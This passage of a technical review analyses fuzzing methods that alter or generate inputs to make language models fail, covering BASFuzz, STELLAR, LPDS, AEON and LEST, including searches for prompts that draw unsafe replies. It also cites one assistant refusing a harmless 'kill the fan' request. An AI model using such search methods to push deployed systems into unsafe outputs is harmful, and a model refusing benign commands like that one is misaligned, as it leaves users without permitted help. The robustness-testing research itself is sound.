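BASFuzz always accepts a text that gets a lower BLEU score than the unaltered input. If the score is higher by x, BASFuzz accepts the text with probability exp(−x/T), where T is the temperature. After t rounds, T = 1/(1 + 0.3 ln(1 + t)), so T falls from 1 to 0.58 over the first ten rounds.

| Rise in BLEU | Chance of acceptance at the start | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
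| 0.05 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 71% |
| 0.40 | 67% | 50% |

The rule nearly always accepts a text that leaves the translation slightly better than before, although such a text is no use to the tester. The rule would be strict if scores ran from 0 to 100, since a rise of 5 points would then have less than a 1% chance of acceptance at the start. It is also looser than ordinary annealing because it compares a new candidate with the seed, not with the current text. If the seed scores 0.50 and the search has already found a text that scores 0.30, the rule automatically accepts a new text that scores 0.45, even though it is worse for the tester than the text the search already had.

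#### The beam width

To measure entropy, BASFuzz divides each text's BLEU score by the total to get shares p, then calculates H = −Σ p ln p. Xiao and colleagues interpret high entropy as a sign that the texts differ greatly and the beam should be wider. But entropy is highest when all the scores are equal. Four texts that each score 0.3 give an entropy of 1.39, while scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.09. The formula therefore tends to widen the beam when the scores are alike, which is the opposite of what Xiao and colleagues intend.

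The new beam width is the smallest of 6, b + 1 and b × (1 + H/6), with a minimum of 2, where b is the old width and H is the entropy. Entropy is never negative, so neither b + 1 nor b × (1 + H/6) can be smaller than b. The formula can therefore keep or widen the beam but cannot narrow it, although Xiao and colleagues say that one of its purposes is to narrow the beam when the search is converging.

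The algorithm lowers b only in step 6, by 1, when the best text takes one place. This happens in at least nine rounds out of ten, and the formula adds at most 1 per round. A beam that starts at two will therefore grow very slowly and may never come near its limit of six.

#### Keeping the best text

The probability of keeping the best text is 0.9 + 0.1p*, where p* is the best text's share of the total weight when each text is weighted by exp(−BLEU). p* is supposed to be large when the best text is far ahead. Suppose the best of ten texts has a BLEU score of 0.25 and the other nine score 0.50. The best text then has a weight of 0.78 and the others 0.61 each, so p* is 0.125, compared with 0.1 if all ten were equal. The probability of keeping the best text rises only from 91.0% to 91.25%.

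The random draw in step 7 uses similar weights, so it barely favours good texts. In this example, a text that scores 0.25 would be only 1.28 times as likely to be drawn first as one that scores 0.50. An ordinary beam search would take the best texts. Under the printed formulas, BASFuzz usually carries forward the best text it has found and a few others chosen almost at random. That may be a good way to search, but the explanation describes a more finely adjusted process. The released code may differ from the formulas.

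### What the experiments found

Xiao and colleagues tested BASFuzz on translation from Czech, German and Russian into English, and on classification of financial news, general news and film reviews. The targets were five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Phi-4, InternLM2.5, Yi-1.5 and Llama 3. For each combination, they picked 1,000 seeds at random and averaged the results of six repetitions. The table shows each task's average over all five models and three datasets.

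| Fuzzer | Success, translation | Words changed, translation | Success, classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASFuzz | 77.7% | 3.7% | 78.3% |
| MORPHEUS | 72.4% | 17.4% | not tested |
| ABS | 62.9% | 8.5% | 73.3% |
| ABFS | 58.7% | 6.9% | 71.2% |
| VFA | 58.5% | 4.7% | not tested |
| Seq2Sick | 49.6% | 5.1% | not tested |
| GreedyFuzz | 4.9% | 5.1% | 33.1% |
| TextFooler | not tested | not tested | 67.9% |
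| PWWS | not tested | not tested | 66.3% |

BASFuzz had the highest success rate in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. The 90.3% in the paper's abstract is BASFuzz's best translation result, for German with Llama 3, not an average.

BASFuzz has a modest lead of 5.3 percentage points over MORPHEUS, the tool that changes inflections. For Russian with Mistral the lead is only 0.012 points (70.525% against 70.513%), and this is the only BASFuzz success rate in translation that the paper does not mark as statistically significant. The difference in the number of words changed is more impressive. In a 30-word input, 3.7% is about one word and 17.4% is about five, so a tester who wants to know which word caused a failure would much prefer BASFuzz's tests.

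The denominator of the success rates is also uncertain. If each of the six runs used 1,000 seeds, every average would be a multiple of one sixtieth of a percentage point, but 70.525% is not. The researchers may have excluded seeds whose unaltered translation already scored below 0.2, but the paper does not mention this.

The results do not give a stable ranking of the models either. In translation, BASFuzz succeeded less often against Phi-4 (69.1%) than against any other model, but in classification it succeeded more often (85.5%). Larger models were not always more robust. In translation, BASFuzz succeeded 86.3% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 72.1% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Mistral.

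#### Moving from classification to translation

The claim that fuzzers designed for classification lose 14% to 85% of their effectiveness on translation comes from these averages. The average fell from 73.3% to 62.9% for ABS (a relative loss of 14%), from 71.2% to 58.7% for ABFS (18%), and from 33.1% to 4.9% for GreedyFuzz (85%).

Xiao and colleagues made GreedyFuzz themselves as a baseline for this comparison. Without it, the range would be 14% to 18%. Even that range may have little to do with open-ended output, because ABS and ABFS may have been unable to alter the texts to be translated. They take their synonyms from WordNet, which covers only English.

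#### Why did GreedyFuzz do so badly?

GreedyFuzz's success rate in translation was between 2% and 9% for every model and language. Xiao and colleagues say only that GreedyFuzz follows standard fuzz testing and uses a classical greedy search. They consider such searches prone to getting stuck in local optima, but this can hardly explain such a low rate.

MORPHEUS also chooses the most damaging form of each word as it goes, and it reached 72.4%. In classification, the greedy fuzzers TextFooler and PWWS had about twice GreedyFuzz's success rate. In translation against Phi-4, GreedyFuzz scored 2% to 4%, while an ordinary beam search with BASFuzz's replacement words scored 55% to 64%. Keeping a few more texts in each round seems unlikely to explain this gap, especially since BASFuzz's successes usually change only one or two words in inputs of 30 to 50 words. A greedy search with the same replacement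 words should find many of these successes.

GreedyFuzz may have had poorer replacement words, a rule that stopped it too early or an error in its code. Whatever the reason, its low score is weak evidence about greedy search. But if the researchers counted successes the same way for every fuzzer, the low score does mean that few seeds counted as failures before any alteration, because GreedyFuzz would have got credit for those too.

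#### What the search contributes

Xiao and colleagues ran BASFuzz on Phi-4 with parts of the loop removed. These are the averages for the three languages:

| Version | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 60.3% | 8.1% |
| With entropy-based width only | 61.9% | 7.1% |
| With annealing only | 64.1% | 5.8% |
| Full BASFuzz | 69.1% | 3.8% |

Annealing alone adds 3.8 percentage points and variable beam width alone adds 1.6, but together they add 8.7. Xiao and colleagues credit both parts for the gain. The pattern is the same in all three languages, so it is probably not chance, but it is hard to explain from the printed formulas, because the annealing rule rejects few texts and the width formula cannot narrow the beam.

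The simplest possible explanation is that the extra texts help, whatever rule selects them. The paper does not report the fixed beam width used in the versions without the entropy rule. If it was two, the full version may have gained from a slightly wider beam. Comparing BASFuzz with fixed beams of three, four and six would test this explanation. The experiment also never removes only the rule for keeping the best text, although from the formulas that rule looks like the most important part of the loop.

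The replacement words matter about as much as the search. BASFuzz's loop with WordNet synonyms, one of the versions in the word-source experiment, can be compared with ABS, which uses WordNet too. These are the success rates against Phi-4 in translation:

| Search | WordNet synonyms | BASFuzz's replacement words |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier beam search | 49.7% (ABS) | 60.3% (ordinary beam) |
| BASFuzz's loop | 58.7% | 69.1% |

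Changing the search adds about 9 points in either column, and changing the words adds 10 or 11 in either row. The comparison is rough because ABS is not quite an ordinary beam search, but about half of BASFuzz's lead over ABS on this model seems to come from better words.

None of these experiments includes a random search, which would try the same replacements without using the target's responses. In Tan and colleagues' test of MORPHEUS, random choices caused more than half of the fall in BLEU. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* compared its search algorithms with random search on two tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The algorithms did significantly better in every case, which is good evidence that feedback can help, but they were choosing combinations of alterations, not individual words. BASFuzz still needs its own random baseline,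 particularly if its loop draws most of the beam almost at random.

### What the comparison leaves out

Every method in the table alters a seed text and uses the target's responses to choose the changes. Xiao and colleagues criticise generation-based and learning-based fuzzers at length, but their comparison does not include a set of prepared rules like MTTM's or a neural generator, so the success rates do not measure how BASFuzz compares with those two families. They also excluded any method that took more than 180 minutes per success, which is a reasonable limit for a practical tool but ruled out BAE and BERT-Attack.

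The five target models date from 2024 and are several generations old. Xiao and colleagues chose open models so that others could repeat the work, and they leave commercial closed models for future research. A newer model might resist single-word changes much better, or it might fail just as often because a fluent translation in different words can also score below 0.2. The published results don't show which is true, so anyone who wants to use BASFuzz on a current product should first run it on a small sample and read the translations it reports as failures.

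## Designs that combine the families, and trials of one against another

Some fuzzers combine one family's way of producing inputs with another's way of searching. A language model can write the texts while an evolutionary search selects their content, or a search can select the numbers that go into a template. Researchers usually test such a fuzzer against simpler methods, and these baseline comparisons come closest to testing the families against each other.

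A method can win such a trial because of how it searches or because of the source of its inputs. If both methods draw on the same possible inputs and only one uses the target's responses, the difference in results measures the value of feedback. It measures the value of the source when both search in the same way but one fills in templates and the other has a language model write the texts. If the search and the source both differ, the trial can't show which of them mattered.

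### Evolving the description of a test

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer with elements of all three families. People define a list of features in advance, a language model writes the texts, and feedback guides the choice of features. The features concern a test's content, style or perturbations (deliberate flaws in the wording). For a car's navigation assistant, the content features include the type of venue, the cuisine and the minimum rating, and the style features include politeness and slang. The perturbations are deleted words, fillers such as "hm", and homophones (words that sound alike), which imitate speech recognition errors. The tests for this assistant have 13 features, with 11.7 million combinations of values.

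1. STELLAR draws 20 combinations at random. Rules remove values that don't belong together, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop.
2. GPT-4o-mini turns each combination into a request. For a polite, unperturbed request for an Italian bar with a rating of 4, it writes "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".
3. STELLAR sends the requests to the assistant and scores the replies.
4. It picks parents among the combinations, favouring those that drew bad replies, and exchanges some of their values. An Italian restaurant and a German bar may become a German restaurant and an Italian bar.
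5. It changes a few values at random, has the new requests written and run, and removes near-duplicates.
6. It keeps the 20 most promising combinations and returns to step 4 until the time runs out.

STELLAR stores each combination as a list of numbers. Mutation usually changes a value on a scale, such as a rating, only slightly, but it can change a cuisine to any other.

STELLAR has no seed text whose meaning it must preserve. It can find more failures by generating harder requests or more awkwardly worded ones, so its results measure more than sensitivity to wording.

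### How STELLAR scores a reply

In the safety tests, GPT-4o-mini rates each reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and the search favours low scores. After the search, the same model labels every reply safe or unsafe, and these labels determine the failure count.

Replies from the navigation assistant get two scores. The first rates the wording, with 55% of the weight on relevance, 30% on directness and 15% on whether the reply offers a next step. The second compares the suggested venue with the request, weighting venue type twice as heavily as any other requirement. A test fails if either score is below 0.75.

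This threshold can pass a wrong suggestion and may fail a correct one. Suppose a driver asks for an Italian restaurant with a rating of 4, and the assistant suggests a Chinese restaurant with that rating. The venue score is at least (2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75, which is a pass, although Sorokin and colleagues give this kind of mistake as an example of a failure. If the middle grade for directness earns half marks, a correct suggestion in a slightly wordy reply with no next step would score 0.55 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.70 for wording, which is a failure.

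### STELLAR against methods without feedback

Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with three methods that ignore the target's responses. Random search picks feature values at random, and the 4-wise method picks combinations to cover the possible value combinations of any four features. ASTRAL has a language model write tests for every cell of a fixed grid. The researchers used it only in the safety tests, for which it was designed. They gave every method two hours per run for safety and three for navigation, and repeated each run six times.

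STELLAR found the most failures in every setting, on average 2.5 times as many as the baselines and up to 4.3 times as many. The share of its safety tests that failed ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for Mistral 7B.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, repeated the comparison with newer LLMs and added assistants that control a car's windows, lights and heating. Each run lasted two hours. The table shows the average number of failures per run across the LLMs tested.

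| Target | LLMs | STELLAR | Random | 4-wise | ASTRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions | 6 | 207 | 77 | 83 | 82 |
| Navigation, open-source assistant | 3 | 136 | 50 | 48 | not tested |
| Navigation, BMW's assistant | 3 | 196 | 125 | 122 | not tested |
| Car control, open-source assistant | 3 | 90 | 25 | 57 | not tested |

STELLAR and random search used the same features, text generator, judge and time limit, so the difference between their results is good evidence that feedback helps. The number of tests could still vary with the speed of the cloud services, so Sorokin and colleagues repeated unusually slow runs.

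Feedback helped much less on BMW's own car-control prototype. The researchers report a significant advantage for guided search with only one of the three LLMs, GPT-4o. Even with GPT-4o, one of the two new versions of STELLAR introduced in the follow-up averaged 278 failures, slightly fewer than random search's 281. The researchers don't explain this result. If the features have little influence on whether the prototype fails, the scores do little to guide the search.

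Using the same judge for every method also doesn't make the comparison entirely fair. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.79 as a judge of safety on 1,000 questions and answers with known labels. Random search finds the judge's mistakes by chance, but its scores steer a guided search towards them, as a classifier's scores do when used to train a generator. GPT-4o-mini also makes the final decision, so it may repeat the same mistakes. Some of STELLAR's lead could therefore come from false alarms. Having people label a random sample of each method's failures would show how much.

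Some of the car-control failures are real faults, and others are doubtful. When the fuzzer asked BMW's prototype to turn off a reading light, shut down the climate control and "kill the fan", the prototype replied that it could not answer, perhaps because of the word "kill". Another request was "Turn the headlights and the reading light in front left and rear left." The prototype left the lights off, and the fuzzer recorded a failure because the expected result was that they would turn on, although a person could not have been sure of that from the wording.

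### Searching for different failures

An evolutionary search tends to return to what has already worked, like the reinforcement-learning generator that repeats its best test. In the first study, Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures from all the methods into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached. On four of the six LLMs in the safety tests, STELLAR reached fewer clusters than random search, although it found more failures. On Mistral 7B, for example, STELLAR reached 82% of the clusters and random search reached 92%.

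The follow-up study tries to correct this in two ways. First, the fuzzer keeps an archive of failures and adds a new one only if its text is sufficiently different from the rest. The search then favours distance from the archive as well as bad replies. Second, the fuzzer regularly replaces its least useful combinations with new ones. STELLAR-D draws these at random, while STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each place and takes the one furthest from the archive.

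The next table compares STELLAR-DS with the original. The last three columns give the share of failure clusters that each method reached.

| Target | Failures: STELLAR | Failures: STELLAR-DS | Clusters: STELLAR | Clusters: STELLAR-DS | Clusters: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions | 207 | 120 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
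| Car control, open-source | 90 | 50 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

On all four targets, STELLAR-DS found more varied failures than STELLAR but between a quarter and nearly half fewer in total. The paper nevertheless concludes that the two kinds of search have comparable failure rates. It also reports no significant difference between them in the safety tests. That is hard to reconcile with the results for GPT-4o, where STELLAR averaged 216 ± 17 failures and STELLAR-DS 114 ± 14.

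Across all five applications, including BMW's car-control prototype, STELLAR-DS and random search each covered an average of 78% of the clusters. STELLAR had lost the variety of random search, and the archive in STELLAR-DS restored it while keeping part of the gain from feedback.

The cluster shares come from samples of equal size, so they measure how varied a method's failures are, regardless of how many it finds. A developer who reads every failure from a two-hour run might still see more kinds with the original STELLAR, because it finds so many more failures. If the developer has time to read only 50, STELLAR-DS is probably the better choice.

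### Looking for hard versions of a template

Testers usually try a random sample of a template's versions. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS* (logic-preserving difficulty scaling), search for the hard versions instead. LPDS combines a generation-based source with a mutation-based search, which changes the names, objects and numbers in a problem but not the steps of its solution.

The search needs a score that shows how close the model is to failing, even when its answer is right. LPDS first collects up to 200 correct answers to other versions of the same template. It then measures how unusual a new answer is compared with them, using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. The score is based on the Mahalanobis distance:

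score = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the average hidden state over the new answer, μ is the mean for the correct answers, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary. If each hidden state were a single number instead of a long list, the formula would be the squared difference from the mean divided by the variance. For example, if the correct answers had a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, a new answer at 16 would score 36/4 = 9.

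For Llama 3.1 8B on school arithmetic, a wrong answer had an 80% chance of scoring higher under LPDS than a right one from the same template. A simpler score, the number of word changes needed to turn the new answer into the nearest correct one, did almost as well, at 78%. The simpler score needs only the model's output, whereas LPDS reads the hidden states and uses the model's internal word vectors to filter candidates, so it is not a black-box method.

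LPDS uses a beam search with 16 active versions. In each round, it changes one value at a time in each active version and adds some random versions for variety. It then picks 16 candidates for each active version, partly with the lightweight filter and partly at random. LPDS runs the model on these candidates and keeps the 16 highest-scoring versions overall for the next round. Over 15 rounds, it runs the model on at most 15 × 16 × 16 = 3,840 versions of the template.

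On the arithmetic templates, Llama 3.1 8B's median accuracy on the 16 active versions was 0% after only six rounds. Low accuracy is expected among these versions because LPDS keeps the ones that look most like failures. The 16 highest-scoring versions in a large random sample would probably have low accuracy too. Across all the versions tried during the search, the model still answered about 72% correctly.

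Mondorf and colleagues make a fairer comparison by setting everything the search tried against an equal number of random versions. Both methods used the same templates, models and marking. Relative to the original problems, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the versions from the search and by 9.7% on the random ones. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the falls were 9.0% and 2.2%. LPDS also needed its 200 reference answers, but that is a small number compared with 3,840.

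Another experiment supports the value of feedback. When Mondorf and colleagues tripled the proportion of random candidates that LPDS adds, the error rate fell for all four models they tested, for example from 14.5% to 10.6% for Qwen 2.5 32B.

The search's results are harder to interpret because it can choose numbers as well as names, and 17 × 13 is harder than 20 × 10 even though the logic is the same. Mondorf and colleagues observe that versions with medium scores typically led to minor arithmetic mistakes. Making more mistakes with awkward numbers is a real weakness, but a different one from failing when a name changes from Sophia to Claire. Running the search once with the numbers fixed and once with the names fixed would separate the two.

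The hard versions were also useful for training. Mondorf and colleagues took versions that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong, divided them into thirds by score, and trained a separate copy of the model on each third. Accuracy on a test set rose from 69.3% to 72.9% with the lowest-scoring third and to 83.0% with the highest. Each template supplied both training and test problems, though, so the copies may have partly learned the templates.

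### Choosing which alterations to use

*Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* searches a fixed set of 240 metamorphic relations, built from 42 ways of altering a text, for a good group of 3 to 30 tests. Each test makes one alteration or combines up to four. The full set is generation-based, and so is the chosen group, because a tester can apply it to new texts without further search.

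A good group causes many failures and uses few tokens (the pieces of text by which LLM providers usually charge). To discourage unfair tests, the method multiplies the failure rate by the similarity between the original and altered texts. Alterations with a failure rate of 33% and a similarity of 0.87 score 0.29. Alterations that nearly destroy the text might have a failure rate of 68% but a similarity of 0.11, so they score only 0.07.

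The study compared four evolutionary algorithms with random choice on sentiment analysis and summarising. All five methods used the same alterations, target models and pool of 600 texts, and each ran 30 times. The algorithms' advantage over random choice was mostly large. But according to the published procedure, random search kept the group that caused the most failures and ignored tokens, while the comparison counted both failures and tokens. Some of the advantage may therefore come from choosing groups that use fewer tokens.

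MOEA/D found the best groups but was the slowest of the four algorithms. A run on sentiment analysis took 12 to 18 hours, compared with about 3.5 to 6.4 hours for the other three, and a run on summarisation took nearly ten times as long as theirs.

Three alterations recurred among the best groups for both models and both tasks: replacing letters with similar-looking digits ("meet" becomes "m33t"), adding a random word, and replacing a word with a synonym. A tester with a small budget could start with these three. They are less certain to work on other models, since the study tested only two. Adding a random word can also change a sentence's meaning, and the similarity score may not reflect the change.

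The four algorithms mostly chose tests with a single alteration. Combinations made up about a third of their tests, compared with around 85% for random search, a share inferred from the reported averages. This result may depend on how the method scores tests, because combining alterations probably lowers the score for similarity more than it raises the score for failures.

### What the trials reveal about the source of inputs

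All these trials support the use of feedback, except for the weak results on BMW's car-control prototype. They provide much less evidence about sources, because the methods compared in each trial usually used the same one. In Sorokin and colleagues' studies, a language model wrote the texts for every method. LPDS and its baseline used the same templates, and the five methods for choosing alterations all chose from the same 240.

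ASTRAL is a partial exception. STELLAR beat it easily, but STELLAR had both feedback and a larger set of features, including spelling errors and filler words. Sorokin and colleagues left ASTRAL with its own features because they considered a full grid of the larger set infeasible. Their table gives that grid 5,600 combinations, which can't be right because the features include 13 safety categories and three levels of slang, and 5,600 is not divisible by 13 or 3. A grid of that size would take only about 11 hours, at about 1,000 tests per two-hour run.

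Neither ASTRAL nor random search uses feedback, so comparing them excludes its effect. In the follow-up, random search on the larger feature set found an average of 77 failures, and ASTRAL found 82. Without feedback, the extra features apparently did not help, so most of STELLAR's lead over ASTRAL probably comes from feedback. A feedback-guided search might have improved results on ASTRAL's smaller grid just as much.

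Even without feedback, how a fuzzer samples from a source can affect how many failures it finds and how varied they are. On the open-source car-control assistant, the 4-wise method found 57 failures per run and random search found 25, using the same features and the same language model. But the 4-wise failures were much less varied, reaching 28% of the clusters compared with 54% for random search. On the other targets in the follow-up, the two methods found similar numbers of failures.

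The clearest evidence about sources is still the BASFuzz experiment with four collections of replacement words. But all four supplied single words, so the experiment does not compare templates with texts written by a language model.

A tester cannot compare the families by the success rates in each fuzzer's own paper. BASFuzz's success rate is a share of seeds, each of which may take many queries, while STELLAR's 80% against Mistral 7B is a share of individual tests. The tasks, targets and judges also differ.

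Arithmetic problems would suit a direct comparison because each has a definite answer. One fuzzer could fill in templates, another could have a language model rewrite the problems, and a third could replace single words. Each would run once with feedback and once without, on the same problems and models and with the same number of queries, and people would check that the altered problems still had the same answers. The six results would show how much feedback helps each fuzzer, how the fuzzers compare when the search is the same, and whether the best one without feedback is still the best with it. The ranking could change because a fuzzer that produces mostly easy tests and a few very hard ones would do badly in a random sample but could do well when feedback guides the search.

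## Deciding whether the software failed and whether the test was fair

A fuzzer's success rate depends on its oracle, the check that decides whether the software failed. The oracle can misjudge an output. It can also compare a good output with an outdated expected answer, because altering the input changed the right answer. Both mistakes cause false alarms and can hide real failures.

### What can serve as an oracle

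The August 2026 survey of 125 studies on fuzzing AI systems sorts oracles into four types. Specification-based oracles, used in 44 studies, check an output against a rule, a safety requirement or a metamorphic relation. Differential oracles, used in 35, compare models or different implementations of the same software. Another 26 studies use crash oracles, and 25 use inconsistency-based oracles, which detect unexpected changes in a prediction. The counts add up to 130 because some studies use more than one type.

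Crash oracles are most common in tests of software libraries and compilers. A language model produces some text for almost any input, so a crash usually points to a fault in the program around it, such as the code that reads its replies. Testers of language software therefore need other oracles:

| Oracle | What the tester needs | Possible cause of a false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
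| Changed label | a seed that the target labels correctly | the alteration changed the correct label | a label that should have changed but didn't |
| Score below a threshold | a reference output | a good answer uses different words | a serious error that changes few words |
| Broken metamorphic relation | a rule linking two outputs | the rule doesn't hold for this input | the same mistake in both outputs |
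| Disagreement between models | a second model | both answers are acceptable | a mistake that both models make |
| Judge model | instructions for the judge | the judge condemns a good answer | the judge accepts a bad answer |

Disagreement between systems is a good oracle for compilers, because two compilers should turn the same code into programs that behave alike. It also works for arithmetic, where two different answers can't both be right, but it works poorly for translation, where good answers often differ. Several recent fuzzers use a judge model because it can assess open-ended text without a reference, but their results then depend on how often the judge is wrong.

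### BLEU below 0.2

For translation, Xiao and colleagues count a BASFuzz test as a success when the output's BLEU score falls below 0.2. The score is based on the runs of one to four words that the output shares with a reference translation. BASFuzz alters the source text, but the reference remains a translation of the original.

The unchanged reference causes trouble when BASFuzz replaces a word with a narrower one, such as "vehicle" with "car". Suppose the seed is "Das Fahrzeug prallte gegen einen Baum und fing Feuer", with the reference "the vehicle hit a tree and caught fire". The fuzzer replaces "Fahrzeug" (vehicle) with "Auto" (car). These are the scores for three invented outputs, ignoring punctuation:

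| Source word | Target's translation | Faithful to its source? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahrzeug | the vehicle hit a tree then burst into flames | yes | 0.45 |
| Auto | the car hit a tree then burst into flames | yes | 0 |
| Auto | the car hit a tree and never caught fire | no | 0.37 |

In the second row, the target translated the new word correctly, but the longest run of words that its output shares with the reference is now "hit a tree". The score is zero because they share no run of four words. Some BLEU programs avoid this by counting half a match where there is none, which would give 0.19, but that is still a failure. The third translation means the opposite of the source and passes. One changed word usually lowers the score less in a longer sentence, but BASFuzz searches for the changes that lower it most.

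If the translation of an unaltered seed already scored below 0.2, the fuzzer would also get credit for a failure it did not cause. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) rules this out by considering only inputs that the model gets right before the attack. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they removed low-scoring seeds, although GreedyFuzz's very low success rate suggests that few remained.

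If seeds that already scored below the threshold were removed, the success rates describe only the texts that the target translated well enough to begin with, and readers need to know how many those were. Seeds just above the threshold are also a problem, because a seed at 0.21 only has to drop slightly to count as a failure. Requiring a minimum fall from the seed's own score would deal with both problems, but not with the outdated reference.

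Another of Xiao and colleagues' results may also have more to do with the references than with the models. They ran the tests that BASFuzz had generated for Phi-4 on Llama 3, where an average of 87.1% also succeeded, and they conclude that the tests expose weaknesses both models share. But if an altered text no longer matches its reference, a competent translation will tend to score low whichever model produces it. Only 55.3% of the tests generated for Llama 3 succeeded on Phi-4, so unsuitable references can't explain everything. Having bilingual readers check 100 of the shared failures would help settle the question.

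Xiao and colleagues report no human check of this kind. They report that BASFuzz's successful tests contain an average of 12.5 grammatical errors, the fewest among the fuzzers they compared, and present this as a sign of fewer false alarms. But that average is strangely high for texts of 30 to 50 words in which BASFuzz usually changes one or two. Most of the errors must come from the original texts or from the automatic grammar checker, which may have applied English rules to Czech, German and Russian. Without an error count for the original texts, the figure doesn't show how many errors BASFuzz introduced.

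### What people think of the altered texts

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, includes a human check on 100 sentences per task. Two native English speakers judged whether each altered sentence was similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous. Morris and colleagues object to asking about similarity, because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

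Human raters judged whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with a pass mark of 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, which replaces synonyms using an evolutionary search, averaged 2.70. The alterations introduced grammatical errors in 38% of cases. In one test, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which counted as a success for TextFooler, although a human reader might well have judged the new text negative too.

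Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but made its limits stricter. They required replacement words and whole sentences to be closer to the originals, chose the thresholds to match human ratings, and added a grammar checker. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, which shows how much it can depend on the changes a fuzzer is allowed to make. Stricter limits also remove fair tests, so the drop doesn't mean that three quarters of the original successes were false alarms.

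The standard for a fair test can change which fuzzer looks better. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues held both to the same limits, GeneticAttack's search did better. Test quality also affects repairs. Adding TextFooler's texts to a model's training data lowered the model's accuracy, but adding texts from a stricter version of TextFooler did not.

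An altered review can change its meaning and still be negative, so a low rating for preserving meaning does not prove a false alarm. Conversely, changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. For classification, it is more direct to check whether people still give the altered text the recorded label. People also disagree with some labels on unaltered texts, so they need to label both. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) uses this design and treats a significant gap in people's accuracy between the two as evidence that many altered texts are invalid. It separately measures whether readers suspect that someone has altered the text, since a valid text can still look odd.

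### AEON: sorting out the bad tests automatically

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, studied tests that four tools generated for sentiment analysis, inference between sentences and the detection of equivalent questions. They found that 44% were false alarms and 85% either changed the meaning too much or read unnaturally. One inference test changed the first sentence from "British action wouldn't have mattered" to "Welsh action wouldn't have mattered", while the second sentence still said that British action would have made a big difference. The two sentences contradicted each other before the change but not after, so a model that changed its answer was right.

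This is far more than the 6 to 10 false alarms per 100 successes that BAE's own human study implies. BAE was only one of the four tools, and another, which used a particle swarm, had no limits on how it altered a text. The tasks also differ, and inference is especially fragile because a single name can decide the answer. The 44% is therefore an average for a particular mix of tools and tasks and can't be used as a correction for other fuzzers.

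AEON gives each altered text two scores. To score meaning, it takes a five-word window centered on each changed word. A language model turns every word into a vector that depends on its context, and AEON compares the windows and the full texts by cosine similarity. The meaning score combines the lowest window similarity, the average window similarity and the similarity of the full texts. Comparing windows keeps the many unchanged words from masking the effect of the changed one. The context in each window also helps with words that have several meanings. For example, one tool changed "after 100% charged", in a question about an iPhone, to "after 100% indicted", but "indicted" is a synonym for "charged" only in the legal sense.

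To score naturalness, AEON hides each word in turn and uses a language model to estimate how probable that word is there. It combines the lowest probability with the average, so one very unlikely word can lower the score of an otherwise fluent sentence.

Huang and colleagues compared AEON's scores with human judgments. The area under the curve was 0.742 for meaning and 0.63 for naturalness. Given a good test and a bad one picked at random, AEON therefore ranks them correctly about 74% of the time for meaning and 63% for naturalness, compared with 50% for guessing. AEON beat the other automatic measures, but it is much better suited to deciding which tests a person should read first than to accepting or rejecting a single test. Its correlation with human ratings of meaning was 0.922, which is surprisingly high next to 0.742 and may describe averages over groups of tests.

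### LEST: checking tests as the fuzzer makes them

A fuzzer can also run such checks during the loop and drop bad texts before altering them further. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) does this in LEST, a fuzzer that tests whether models refuse harmful requests as their developers say they do in published documents. LEST was run on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with 97 seed requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of prompts that a safe model should refuse.

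LEST picks a text from its pool at random and applies one of seven operators, also at random. It can replace words with related ones, insert or delete an adjective or adverb, change "I" to "a person" or the reverse, paraphrase the request, or swap the social group that it mentions. The new text joins the pool if it passes four checks:

| Check | LEST rejects the text if |
|---|---|
| Grammar | a neural classifier rates its acceptability below 0.5 |
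| Fluency | its perplexity is more than twice the seed's |
| Meaning | its cosine similarity to the seed is below 0.80 (not used for swapped groups) |
| Novelty | its characters are more than 95% similar to the seed's or to those of the text it came from |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, here GPT-2. For a text of n words, it is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p), where p is the probability of each word given the words before it. Suppose LEST replaces one word with another that is 1,000 times less likely, and the other probabilities stay the same. In a ten-word request, the perplexity rises by a factor of 1,000^(1/10), or just under 2, so the text barely passes the limit. In a 40-word request, it rises by only 19%, so the limit is much weaker for long texts.

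Moshood and colleagues ran LEST five times for 20 minutes each. They then applied stricter limits to select 1,836 tests, requiring a similarity of at least 0.85 and a good deal of new wording, and considering the most heavily altered texts first. The LEST paper calls the method mutation-based, but LEST never uses the target's replies to choose an alteration. It is therefore closer to a generation-based fuzzer if mutation-based fuzzing is defined as requiring feedback.

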